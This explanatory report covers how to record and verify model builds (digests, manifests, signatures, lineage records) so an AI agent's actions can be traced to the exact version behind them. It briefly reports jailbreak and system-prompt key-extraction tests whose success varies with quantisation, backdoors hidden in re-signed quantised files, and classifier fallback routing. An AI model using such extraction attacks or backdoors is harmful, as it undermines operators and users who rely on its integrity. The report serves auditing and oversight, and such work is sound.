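# Recording and preserving model builds so that an AI agent's behaviour can be traced to the exact version that produced it

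## What has to be identified when an agent acts

An AI agent is a program that passes a task to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's answers, such as running commands, editing files or querying a database. When an action does damage or surprises the agent's owner, somebody will want to know which model produced it. Many logs contain only a model name, such as "gpt-4o" or "opus", and a provider can change the model, or the software around it, without changing the name. Recording and preserving model builds means noting enough about every run of an agent to identify the exact version that answered, and keeping that version for later examination.

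Few people identify models precisely. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. In 53 of them, the model could not be identified because the description lacked details such as a version date or numeric format, and none of the 53 mentioned the problem. Application code has a similar problem. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) ran a code scanner over 200 open-source programs that call language models. The scanner flagged 72 of them (36%) for requesting a model by a name that the provider can redirect. A manual check of 23 of these alerts confirmed 22. The paper does not estimate how many cases the scanner missed, so the true share may well be higher than 36%.

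A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during or after training. To run the weights, software also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the words or pieces of words that the model works on (tokens); a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into a single string; a configuration; and a numeric format, which sets how many bits hold each weight. A build is one fixed set of weights together with these components. One training run can therefore produce different builds.

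A digest identifies a build without relying on the name anyone gave it. It is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same digest, and finding a different file with the same digest is practically impossible. Anyone who has the files can compute it, but the people who most need it usually rent the model over the internet and never see the files, so they have to identify the build by name.

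### The path of one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions (the system prompt), the developer's request, some source files, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may call. It adds settings, such as the model's reasoning effort, and sends everything to a provider along with the name of the model to use. An update to the scaffold can change everything in that message except the model name, and the developer may notice only a new version number.

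The model name an agent requests may not identify a single version. A snapshot is a release of a hosted model that the provider promises not to change, while an alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer snapshot. Pinning means requesting a fixed snapshot, or a digest where the service accepts one, instead of an alias. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the guide to model settings in the coding agent Claude Code, listed three models for the alias "opus": Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own service, Opus 4.7 on Claude Platform on AWS, and Opus 4.6 on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Foundry. Two companies that share a settings file but use different services could call different models. Another setting, "opusplan", calls an Opus model while the agent plans and a Sonnet model while it executes, so a harmful action may come from different weights than the plan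 behind it. A scaffold can at least look up the alias and log the result, since Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a call that resolves an alias to a model ID.

The provider's router sends each request to a deployment, a group of servers that run one build. That deployment may run a different model from the one requested. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity in requests for GPT-5.3-Codex and send the risky ones to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but it also expected false positives among people doing ordinary security work. Intermediaries can also reroute requests, as GitHub (2026) did on 20 July. Its coding assistant passes requests to outside model providers, and it automatically rerouted traffic for GPT 5.3 Codex while the provider was returning errors.

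The serving stack is everything between the request and the weights. Its outermost part is the router, and it also includes the safety filters, inference software, hardware, and the sampling code that draws each token from the probabilities the model computes. All of it can change while the build stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID do not change, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. Anthropic tells customers who see odd behaviour on a previously stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

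The service returns the answer with a served model identifier, a model name that may differ from the one the scaffold requested. Here the answer contains a tool call, a structured request to run a shell command. So far the model has only produced text. The scaffold parses the call, applies any permission rules it has, and runs the command on the developer's machine. A new release of the scaffold with looser permission rules would allow the same tool call that the old release blocked, but the model name in the log would be identical in both cases.

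The scaffold then sends the command's output back in a new request, which follows the same path. A long task can take hundreds of requests, and nothing guarantees that the same model answers them all. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a session with several sub-agents, each a separate conversation with a model that works on part of the task. If Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers block a request from one sub-agent, and the developer has configured a fallback, that sub-agent moves to Opus 4.8 while the others stay on Fable 5. More than one model has then run the session, so the model has to be identified for each request.

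### Three things that "the same model" can mean

After an incident in which an agent deleted files, someone may say it was "the same model" that had passed a safety test a month earlier. This could mean that the weights were the same, that the served system (the build plus its serving stack) was the same, or that the whole agent, including its scaffold, was the same. Each claim needs different evidence, and different parties hold that evidence.

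A digest of the weight files, recorded at the time of the test and again at the time of the incident, shows whether the weights changed between the two. It doesn't show whether somebody edited the chat template, so a claim about the whole build needs a digest of the other files too. With a hosted model, the customer has to rely on the name of a pinned snapshot and the provider's assurance that the snapshot stays the same. Anthropic says that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that it releases any new version under a new ID. There is little reason to doubt this. However, the model ID in a customer's log records what the provider undertook to run, and the log contains no direct evidence that the provider ran it.

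The served system is harder to identify, because it can vary from one request to the next. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in detail. On 5 August 2025 a routing error began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock the peak was 0.18%. About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong servers, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Two customers requesting Sonnet 4 at the same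 time through the same interface could therefore have received answers of different quality, and continued to do so in later requests.

A log of requested names could not have distinguished those two customers, but the provider's record of which deployment handled each request, and which software it was running, would have. The customer can keep the details the provider needs to find that entry: the time, the host through which the request went, the response identifier and the served model identifier. Some services return a little more. Microsoft's guidance on reproducible output describes a system fingerprint, a string that represents the backend configuration the model runs with. A changed fingerprint shows the customer that the backend has changed, but not what changed.

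The strictest claim is that the agent was the same, and an agent's behaviour can change for reasons entirely outside the serving stack. In March and April 2026, users reported that Claude had got worse at coding. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the reports to Claude Code and two related products and confirmed that its API and inference layer were unaffected. One cause was a change in the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March. Another was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the prompt change for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

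The remaining cause was a bug in the scaffold. To save cost, the scaffold was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it discarded older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the root cause, although it owned the model, the serving stack and the scaffold.

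The records for this kind of claim belong to whoever operates the agent: the scaffold's version, the full system prompt, the settings, the tool definitions, and the messages as the scaffold sent them. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101, so a logged version number can place a session before or after the fix. The messages can also show whether a particular session sat idle for an hour and so triggered the bug, which the version number cannot.

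### Reproducing an output, reproducing a score, attributing an act

People often ask for good records so that results are "reproducible", but that word can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. The strictest meaning is reproducing an output exactly, token for token, which requires the same build, the same prompt, the same random draws, and arithmetic that comes out identically each time. Hosted services do not promise this. Some let the customer set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Microsoft describes its version as a best effort that does not guarantee determinism, and warns that requests that allow longer answers will generally be less deterministic. One of the bugs in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem behaved differently depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt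 could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Reproducing a score is less demanding than reproducing every answer. A score is an average over many tasks, so individual answers may differ as long as the average stays within its statistical error, the variation expected from chance alone. For a pass rate *p* over *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An agent that passes 70% of 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If it passes 67% of another 200 tasks of the same kind, the difference is too small to conclude that the model has changed.

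A score does need to be tied to the right build. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech whose original description gave the model only as GPT-4. The method caught 82% of the hateful posts in their test with the snapshot gpt-4-0613, but 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview. Averaging would not remove a gap like that, and a reader of the original publication could not have known which figure to expect.

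Evaluators also have to decide which model's answers a score counts. They faced this decision with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, because its classifiers blocked many test questions and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, so the score it published under one name combined the results of two models. Vals AI published one score that counted the fallback answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Both methods are defensible for a customer who wants to know what the service delivers, but neither measures how Fable 5 would have answered the blocked questions.

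Attributing an act to a build means claiming that the build produced, at a particular time, the tool call that the scaffold ran. Because this is a claim about the past, nobody has to make the model repeat the act. A command that a model would issue once in ten thousand tries is as attributable as one it issues every time, provided that somebody recorded which build produced it. A rerun cannot replace a missing record. If investigators send the old prompt to a snapshot and get the same destructive command, they learn that this snapshot can produce it, but other builds might produce it too. If they get something harmless, the difference may be due to random sampling. Attribution therefore needs better records than either kind of reproduction does, but less determinism.

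In February 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained on the forum Hacker News that the agent had become slower during the day and felt different (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response, where they had expected GPT-5.3-Codex. That one field replaced the user's impression with the name and date of a snapshot, tied to a particular response at a particular second. This is one person's forum post and proves little by itself, though it fits the rerouting that OpenAI describes.

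The field helps only if the scaffold saves it for every request, and even then an evaluator can miss a switch between models. Bricken and colleagues note that a fallback leaves a marker in the response at the point where the model switches, but later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model and carry no marker. They recommend reading the usage data instead, which list each attempt with the model that made it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the response, so an evaluator who had kept only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with work done by Opus 4.8.

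*Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a more adequate record. For each answer that a fallback model gives, Inspect stores the requested model, the model that produced the answer and the chain of handoffs between them. It also covers the unmarked later turns and totals the fallbacks across the agent, its sub-agents and the models that grade the result. With such a log, an investigator can trace a command on the developer's machine to the tool call, then to the response, and then to a served model identifier. Only someone who holds the model files can connect that identifier to a particular set of bytes.

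## How a digest of a model is computed and what it proves

A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) on its own servers has the files, so it can compute a digest itself. The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to produce a different file with the same digest as a given file. A dishonest publisher who is free to choose both files would still need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two with the same digest.

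A build consists of several files, so reducing it to one value takes four steps:

1. List the files that belong to the build.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file.
3. Write a manifest, a text file with one line per file giving its name and digest, and sort the lines by name.
4. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the manifest.

The last value is the digest of the build, and other documents can use it to refer to the whole model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes much the same procedure and calls the last value a root hash.

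The format of the manifest has to be fixed in every detail, because two people with identical files will get different final values if they sort the lines or write the file paths differently. They also have to agree on which files to list. For example, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a model-signing tool from the open-source project Sigstore, by default skips the files that the version-control program Git keeps for its own use. A signature stored in the same folder also has to be left off the list, because it cannot contain its own digest. Anyone who logs a build digest should therefore also log the name and version of the tool that computed it.

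The example below uses invented digests, shortened to eight characters, for a build with two weight files (shards), a tokenizer and a chat template. The right-hand column shows the digests after somebody has added one sentence of default instructions to the chat template.

| File | Original build | After the template edit |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 7c1e04b9 | e25d93a0 |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 41fa8d6c | 41fa8d6c |
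| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | b80327e5 | b80327e5 |
| tokenizer.json | 09d6c1f2 | 09d6c1f2 |
| **Manifest (digest of the build)** | **5ae7b310** | **c46f082d** |

The edit changes one line of the manifest, which changes the final value. The new value looks unrelated to the old one, just as it would if the developer had retrained the model from scratch. An investigator who has only the two final values can tell only that the builds differ. With both manifests, the investigator can also see that the template changed and that the weights and tokenizer stayed the same. The whole manifest is therefore worth keeping, and it takes up a few kilobytes at most.

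### Hash trees for very large builds

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so several processors cannot share the work of hashing one file. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 400 GB file takes nearly seven minutes. Developers usually split large models into shards anyway. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 GB and refuses any above 50 GB. A computer can hash the shards in parallel, but one damaged byte still means checking or downloading a whole shard again.

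A hash tree divides the files more finely. Software cuts the weights into chunks and hashes each one. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one digest, the root, remains. *PoGO* (2025), a proposal for a blockchain whose participants train language models, gives 10 MB as an example chunk size. At that size, a 400 GB build has 40,000 chunks, and 16 rounds of pairing reduce their digests to the root.

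The tree lets a checker verify one chunk without reading the others. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) sets out the calculation. Let *a*₀ be the chunk's digest and *b*₀ the digest of its neighbour in the pair. The checker computes *a*₁ = H(*a*₀ | *b*₀), where H is the hash function and the bar joins two values end to end. The checker then computes *a*₂ = H(*a*₁ | *b*₁), where *b*₁ is the neighbouring digest one level up, and so on to the top. If the last result equals the known root, the chunk is intact and in the right place. For the 400 GB build, this takes 16 neighbouring digests of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes.

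Hash trees also help when a model is too large for the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that checks it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes software that builds the tree as the chunks arrive, so the whole model never has to be in memory at once. When several variants share a base model, the software can verify the common parts once and reuse the result.

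Checking a random sample of chunks is a poor way to find a small change, so an auditor who suspects a small, targeted edit has to hash every chunk. If an attacker has altered one chunk out of 40,000, an auditor who checks *k* random chunks finds it with probability *k*/40,000, and needs 38,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. If the attacker has altered 1% of the chunks, about 300 checks give the same chance of finding an altered chunk.

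The root depends on the chunk size as well as the files. A tool that uses 20 MB chunks will give a different root from one that uses 10 MB chunks, and neither root will match a plain SHA-256 digest of the same file. The log should also record the chunk size for this reason.

### Tags and digests

A container image packages a program with the other software it needs, and many companies run their model servers from such images. A registry stores each image under a name and a tag, such as "server:latest". As with the aliases of hosted models, the publisher can move the tag to a new image at any time, so two machines that fetched "server:latest" a week apart may be running different software. The image also has a manifest with its own digest, and a machine that requests the image by that digest can check that it has received exactly the bytes it requested.

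Container image registries can also hold models. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the GitHub user ralphbean recommends that signatures and test results added later be stored as separate objects linked to the model. Adding them to the model's own entry would change its manifest, and therefore the digest that everyone uses to refer to the model.

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository. Downloads come from the "main" branch by default, and that branch moves forward with every upload. A commit hash identifies the state of the repository after a particular upload. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted the files of a small Qwen model at revision 989aa79, using the tool that the publisher of a 16-bit version had named. The result matched the published version bit for bit. They could not have expected a match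 if they had used whatever files "main" held that day.

A commit hash depends on the author, date, message and previous commit as well as the files, so correcting a spelling mistake in the model's description produces a new hash even though the weights are unchanged. Two copies with the same commit hash therefore contain the same files, but builds with different hashes may still have identical weights. The commit hash is convenient for fetching a build again, while a manifest digest is better for comparing two copies from different places.

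Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, uses tags in the same way as container registries. A name such as "llama3.2:latest" points to a manifest that lists the weights, the template and other parts, each with its SHA-256 digest. Ollama's list of installed models shows the beginning of the manifest's digest as an ID next to each name. If the publisher changes only the template and keeps the tag, a user who downloads the model again will see the same name with a new ID, so an agent's log should record both.

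### Signatures

Anyone can compute a digest, including someone who has tampered with the files. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the digest printed beside it. The digest identifies the bytes but not who vouches for them, which requires a signature. The signer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that manifest.

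*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) standard format for signing models. One signature covers the digests of all the files and is stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to alter the model. Red Hat points out that if each file were signed separately, users could mix signed files from different releases and every file would still pass its own check. In Red Hat's worked example, verification fails after somebody deletes the configuration file from a signed Granite model, although the weights have not changed.

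A thief who steals a private key can use it to sign harmful files. Sigstore lets signers avoid long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account, and records the event in a public log from which nobody can delete entries. The account owner can monitor the log for signatures they did not make.

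To verify a model, the user tells the tool which identity should have signed it, because a stranger's signature is technically as valid as the developer's. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the signed manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this after downloading the model and again immediately before loading it. It also advises developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and release.

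Few publishers sign their models so far. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and that it was the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system Google's Kaggle has tried that signs models with the uploader's identity during upload. Hugging Face did not sign uploads when ralphbean wrote, though the project hoped to persuade it to. The package Sigstore released in October 2025 was still labelled "alpha". A company that downloads an open-weight model today will often find no signature and have to compute and store the digest itself.

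### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Companies use these lists to check quickly whether they run a component found to be faulty. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX and CycloneDX among the dominant formats. Both are formal standards (ISO/IEC 5962:2021 and ECMA-424, respectively), and their recent versions can describe AI models. CycloneDX has a component type for models, and a model's entry can list hashes, each with the name of its algorithm. A model's entry in SPDX can similarly include hashes.

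The hashes are optional in both formats. A bill that gives only a model's name and version has the same weakness as a log that gives only a model's name. Tools that generate these bills can use only what the publisher has written down. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the results of running one such tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill contained a name and a version, but the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. The section describing the model's data, evaluation and limitations was about 20% complete on average. The score counts any field that has content, even if the entry is wrong.

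It would be better to write the bill of materials when the model is made than to write it later. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which creates and signs the bill during training and includes file hashes and details of the training environment. A bill written later can still refer to the right bytes if it names the root hash as its subject, as ralphbean proposes for all signed statements about a model.

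### Converted, quantised and fine-tuned builds

Many people run a quantised version of a model instead of the one its developer released. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Often a third party makes this version and publishes it as a GGUF file, which holds the weights, tokenizer, chat template and other metadata together. The new file's digest has no visible connection to the original's, so the developer's signature does not help the person who runs it.

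Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. An outsider could not have rebuilt the files in any of the 198 from the information recorded with them, because it did not include the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings of the computer that did the quantising. The GGUF format has no field for these details. The source weights and calibration data, however, were obtainable for up to 148 of the repositories.

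Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. With only the information on the model's page, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. The page omitted the exact mix of numeric formats in different parts of the model, which is recorded in the file's header, and a compiler setting that controls whether a multiplication followed by an addition rounds once or twice. Once they supplied both details, the weights matched bit for bit in seven of the eight files on an x86 processor and in five of the eight on an Arm processor. They had to compare the weights piece by piece because the quantising program also writes a local file path into the metadata, which alone would have given two otherwise identical files different digests.

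These experiments show that a changed digest may mean little. Liu and Tsai made two 4-bit versions of one model that differed only in the compiler setting. The versions had perplexities, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 10.750 and 10.744, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In two of the files that failed to match on Arm, only blocks of zeros differed, because the software had stored them as different bytes with the same numerical value. A changed digest could result from a harmless difference of this kind or from a backdoor.

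A lineage record distinguishes builds by linking each one to the build it came from. For a quantised model, Liu and Tsai want whoever quantised it to sign a statement that lists the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the computing environment, and the tokenizer and other components. Anyone can then repeat the conversion and compare digests. The calibration data have to be kept as a file. When Liu and Tsai recomputed them from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and quantising with the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). A signature on the quantised file alone is a weaker safeguard, because a dishonest quantiser can sign a file that contains a backdoor.

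Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, also produces a new build, and CoSAI says that the producer should sign it anew. Sometimes fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the serving software applies on top of the base model. The adapter needs its own digest, and the log needs both digests, because one server can apply different adapters to the same base model for different customers, and the base model's digest would be the same for all of them. If somebody merges the adapter into the base model, this creates a new set of weights, and the lineage record should name the base model and the adapter as its parents.

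If there is no lineage record, researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods that reconstruct a family tree of models, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These techniques could show that an unknown model descends from a known one. They are much less precise than a digest, and the investigator still needs the weights.

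### Loading and behaviour

A matching digest shows that two sets of files are identical, or that a set of files is the one somebody signed, but it doesn't show that a server loaded those files. AWS's *ModelDigests* defines the model digest in SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, as a value that identifies the stored files. An operator could verify one folder and start the server from another by mistake, and the log would contain a correct digest of a model that never ran. Checking the files immediately before loading them makes this mistake less likely, but outsiders need other evidence, such as attestation, to rule it out.

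A digest also contains no information about how a model will behave, so somebody has to run the model to find out. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Signing does let a developer attach test results to a model so that any later change to them can be detected. If the developer's original weights contain a backdoor, every exact copy and every properly documented conversion will still have the right digest and a valid signature.

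## Why an evaluation result holds only for the build that was tested

By the summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4 believed that it had got worse since its release, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then reported figures that seemed to prove the users right. OpenAI was offering snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March and June of that year. Chen and colleagues sent all four snapshots the same prompts, with the randomness setting low, and compared their answers on eight tasks. The table gives some of the results in percent.

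| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? (1,000 questions), correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100), answered | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt, answered | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Programming problems (50), passed as returned | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
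| The same answers with non-code text removed, passed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

The prompt for the prime-number test included an instruction to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 followed it and wrote 638 characters on average. The June version averaged about four characters, the length of "[No]", and classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. Half of them were composite, so about half its answers were right.

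The programming result came from a change in formatting. In June, GPT-4 began to put its code between the marks that chat windows use to display text as code. The prompt had asked for code only, and the program that checked the answers could not run code with these marks around it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the March version, although the gain is uncertain because there were only 50 problems.

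AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model may have an ability but not display it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had not checked whether the June code was correct once the formatting was removed, and all of its test numbers were prime. When AI as Normal Technology tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, so it appeared to have been guessing too. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and a check of the code without the formatting, and the table shows their revised figures.

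March GPT-4 still scored 84% in the revision, which seems to contradict the objection, probably because the two tests used different composite numbers. The critics used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that labels the easy composites correctly and calls everything else prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on the critics'. Zou himself says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

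The objection is a good reason not to say that GPT-4 "got worse", but the March results still don't hold for June. An agent acts on the text it receives, so a change of format can break it as completely as a loss of ability. One of the eight tasks used an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but ignored the format the scaffold required, so the scaffold returned an error. The jailbreak test told the model to play an amoral chatbot. Its figures matter more for safety, because anyone who relied on the March test would have thought the June version far easier to manipulate than it was.

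The same build can answer the same question differently each time, so some variation would have appeared without any change of snapshot. Chen and colleagues measured this with 1,506 questions from opinion polls. When they ran the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between the two snapshots, 27% of its opinions changed. An average score can also change little while many individual answers change. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different.

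### When the tested build is not the released one

Chen and colleagues knew which snapshots they had compared. But a score in an announcement sometimes comes from a different build than the one readers can use, and readers may assume the two are the same.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, announced results for OpenAI's then-unreleased o3 model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard.

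On 100 puzzles the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It had less compute for each answer, could also process images, and had been trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that it had not trained the released model directly on the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed. ARC Prize now calls the earlier model "o3-preview" and has added a notice to the original post, but any table that lists the December score under "o3" still shows a result for a model that OpenAI never released to the public.

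Meta caused a similar confusion with Llama 4 in April 2025. LMArena ranks models by letting visitors vote on their answers. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta's entry came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and many people took it for the Maverick model whose weights Meta had published. They then noticed that the public version lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the public version to its ranking, where several older models beat it, and changed its rules for providers.

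Meta had not completely hidden the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the label "Experimental" was correct and that the site did not specifically forbid customised models. But there was no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. The full name distinguished the two builds, but shortening it to "Llama 4 Maverick" removed the distinction.

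With open-weight models, the tested build and the build in use often differ because users run a quantised version of weights that the developer tested in full precision. Evertz and colleagues measured how quantisation can change a safety result. They put a secret key in the model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The unquantised CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 18% or 19% of attempts, depending on where they obtained the model. A 4-bit version from Ollama revealed it in 15% of attempts and one from TheBloke in 58%, although "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" would accurately describe both. A user also could not have predicted from the number of bits whether the key would leak more or less often. Llama 3.1 8B revealed it in 21% of attempts without quantisation, 10% at 8 bits and 32% at 2 bits.

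### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

These gaps are large enough to notice, but evaluators will miss smaller ones, especially when testing agents, where a single attempt can be so expensive that they make only a few.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint that AISI received later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had completed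 before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Two checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, and people drew opposite conclusions about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) labels them "Early" and "April" and combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, the April version, which Anthropic gave to selected partners that month, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people who said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were therefore right about the checkpoint whose results they had read.

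AISI knew that it had tested two checkpoints. If Anthropic had instead replaced one with the other without telling anyone, could AISI have detected the change from its results on "The Last Ones"?

Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that a gap this large would arise by chance, and it works for small numbers. It assumes that all 20 attempts had the same chance of success, as they would if one build had made them. Nine of the 20 succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 62,120 of them, the split between the two groups of ten is at least as uneven as three and six. The probability is therefore 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so AISI would have had no grounds to suspect a change.

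"Cooling Tower" would not have been conclusive either. Epoch AI reports 0 successes in 10 attempts there for every other model, and a change from 0 to 3 successes has a p-value of about 0.21 under the same test. The average number of completed steps is a finer measure and might have revealed more, but most readers remember completed attacks.

A p-value of 0.37 means that ten attempts with each checkpoint were too few to tell whether one was more capable than the other. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If every attempt used its full token limit, that would take 4 billion tokens per checkpoint.

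Equal scores are also weak evidence that nothing has changed. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint, although different companies trained the two models. A larger test can reveal that something changed, as the thousand questions about prime numbers did for GPT-4. Even then, nobody can work out from the score which build produced it, so the evaluator has to record the build at the time of the test.

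### Scores that mix two builds

A change of build may also affect only part of a test. As Anthropic's 2025 postmortem showed, requests to one model name can go to different servers, and a classifier can route some tasks to a fallback model.

Take two builds behind one name, the first of which passes 60% of an evaluator's tasks and the second 50%. If the service sends 30% of the tasks to the second build, the expected score is

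0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%.

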